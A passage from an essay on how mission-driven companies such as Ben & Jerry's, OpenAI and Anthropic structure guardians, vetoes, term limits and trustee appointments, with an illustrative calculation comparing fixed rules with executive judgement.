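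For example, Unilever's agreement with Ben & Jerry's gave the Ben & Jerry's board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand, and left everything else to Unilever. Nobody seems to have settled in 2000 what would happen if a question about a foreign licence was both a business decision and a moral one. Each side could cite the agreement to support its claim, and Unilever, which controlled the money and the staff, mostly got its way.

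A calculation with invented numbers shows when rules do better than judgement. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 95 per cent of the cases its authors foresaw and 40 per cent of the others, while a leader who is free to decide gets 80 per cent of all cases right. If *u* is the share of cases that nobody foresaw, the rule does better when

0.95 × (1 − *u*) + 0.4 × *u* > 0.8

which means when *u* is below about 0.27. In a settled industry, *u* might be tiny. In AI, where each new model can do things that no earlier one could, it might be 0.4. The rule would then be right 73 per cent of the time, and the leader would do better without it.

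But a company can use the rule for foreseen cases and let someone decide the rest. With *u* at 0.4, this mixed system is right 89 per cent of the time if the leader decides the unforeseen cases, and 85 per cent if they go to an outsider who knows less and gets only 70 per cent of them right. Both results beat the rule alone and the leader alone, but on these numbers the company should let the leader decide the unforeseen cases.

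But the calculation assumes that everyone can tell which cases are surprises. If the leader also decides that, she can call any inconvenient case exceptional, and the rule no longer binds her. The same problem can arise with guardians. OpenAI's charter requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and to ignore what investors stand to gain. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also insisted that the nonprofit's safety committee be able to halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. As Fried and Reiter point out, many AI projects raise some question of safety, so these provisions could reach much further than they seem. How far they reach depends on who decides what counts as a safety question.

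When rules are incomplete, the public has to trust whoever decides the cases they don't cover. Taking those decisions away from the chief executive doesn't remove the need for trust, but it can still help. An outsider with no shares and no product to launch has less reason to misjudge a case in the company's favour, and this may outweigh her lack of knowledge. An independent body might have agreed with all of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause, and the public would then have had much better reason to believe them.

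### Structures that protect the people in charge

A structure that is hard to change protects whoever it favours. Anthropic's founders can say that their joint majority vote keeps impatient investors from taking over the company and abandoning its mission. But as long as enough founders stay, the vote also protects them, and it would do so even if they had abandoned the mission themselves. A company can say that both a check on its leader and a privilege for its leader protect its mission.

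One way to tell these constraints apart is by who can lift them. The founders' vote binds buyers of Anthropic's ordinary shares, who can't lift it, but does little to bind the founders, who hold it. The danger that founders will entrench themselves is therefore a good argument against permanent founder votes but a poor one against giving trustees power over founders.

Trustees can also entrench themselves. Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit choose their own successors, as the nine directors at Ben & Jerry's did. Over time, such a group may fill up with friends of management or people devoted to one cause. The protection from dismissal that makes members independent also makes bad ones hard to remove.

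Term limits are a sensible remedy for entrenchment, but a company can also use them to remove the directors who are supposed to check it, as happened at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 into a new company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent directors and counted time they had already served. The chair and two others immediately became ineligible. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the parent company's two appointees. Magnum reportedly plans to appoint a new independent chair, who will then choose other directors. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

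OpenAI has a partial safeguard against entrenched guardians. The two attorneys general can apparently step in if the nonprofit appoints company directors who act against the mission, or fails to remove them. This gives outsiders a remedy without giving Altman or the investors control of the board. Fried and Reiter suspect that the attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political influence to use it. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year, but the nonprofit can immediately choose their replacements.

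### Which designs help with which problem

No single design deals with all four problems. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each of four common proposals would help.

| Design | Guardians who do harm | Loss of good will | Unforeseen cases | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow veto | Much | Some | Little | Some |
| Fixed terms | Some | Little | Some | Much |
| Duty to give reasons | Some | Some | Some | Some |
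| Outside appointment | Some | Little | Little | Much |

If guardians misuse a narrow veto, such as the short list of halts that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, they cause a delay rather than destroy the company, and the leader keeps her discretion over most of her work. But the veto covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, so it will miss some. Vague wording would cover more dangers, but it would also give the guardians wider power, as at OpenAI. One compromise is to let the guardians impose a short delay, perhaps two weeks, in any unlisted case they consider urgent, and to require someone else's agreement for anything longer.

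Fixed terms work best if they are staggered. Suppose five trustees each serve five years, with one leaving every year. Someone who gained control of appointments would have to wait more than two years for the third vacancy needed for a majority, and a bad trustee would be gone within five. With ten-year terms, the wait would be more than four years, but a bad trustee could stay for ten. Neither length is obviously right. The Ben & Jerry's case suggests that it matters more to fix the terms at the start and to stop the company from changing them for guardians already in office.

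Members of Meta's Oversight Board recommend that oversight bodies publish their reasons, which would have helped in both of Fried and Reiter's cases. The founding documents of Ben & Jerry's describe its mission as "nonpartisan". If its directors had been required to explain in advance how a boycott fitted that word, and what they would do if Unilever resisted, they might have noticed that they had no good answer to the second question. OpenAI's directors told the public only that Altman had not been consistently candid, which gave the staff little reason to side with them. Published reasons may also reduce the effect Frey worries about, since a leader who can see the evidence behind a decision is less likely to take it as a personal insult. But guardians can't always publish everything they know about a dangerous model, and a hostile company may use each explanation in a lawsuit.

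If a court, a scientific academy or a state attorney general chose some of the trustees, the trustees could no longer choose all their own successors. But the check would then depend partly on the motives of whoever made the appointments. If the president appointed Anthropic's trustees, for example, Donald Trump could fill the trust with people who shared his low opinion of the company, and use them to punish it for refusing the Pentagon. Splitting the appointments among several bodies would make this harder, especially if none of them could choose a majority.
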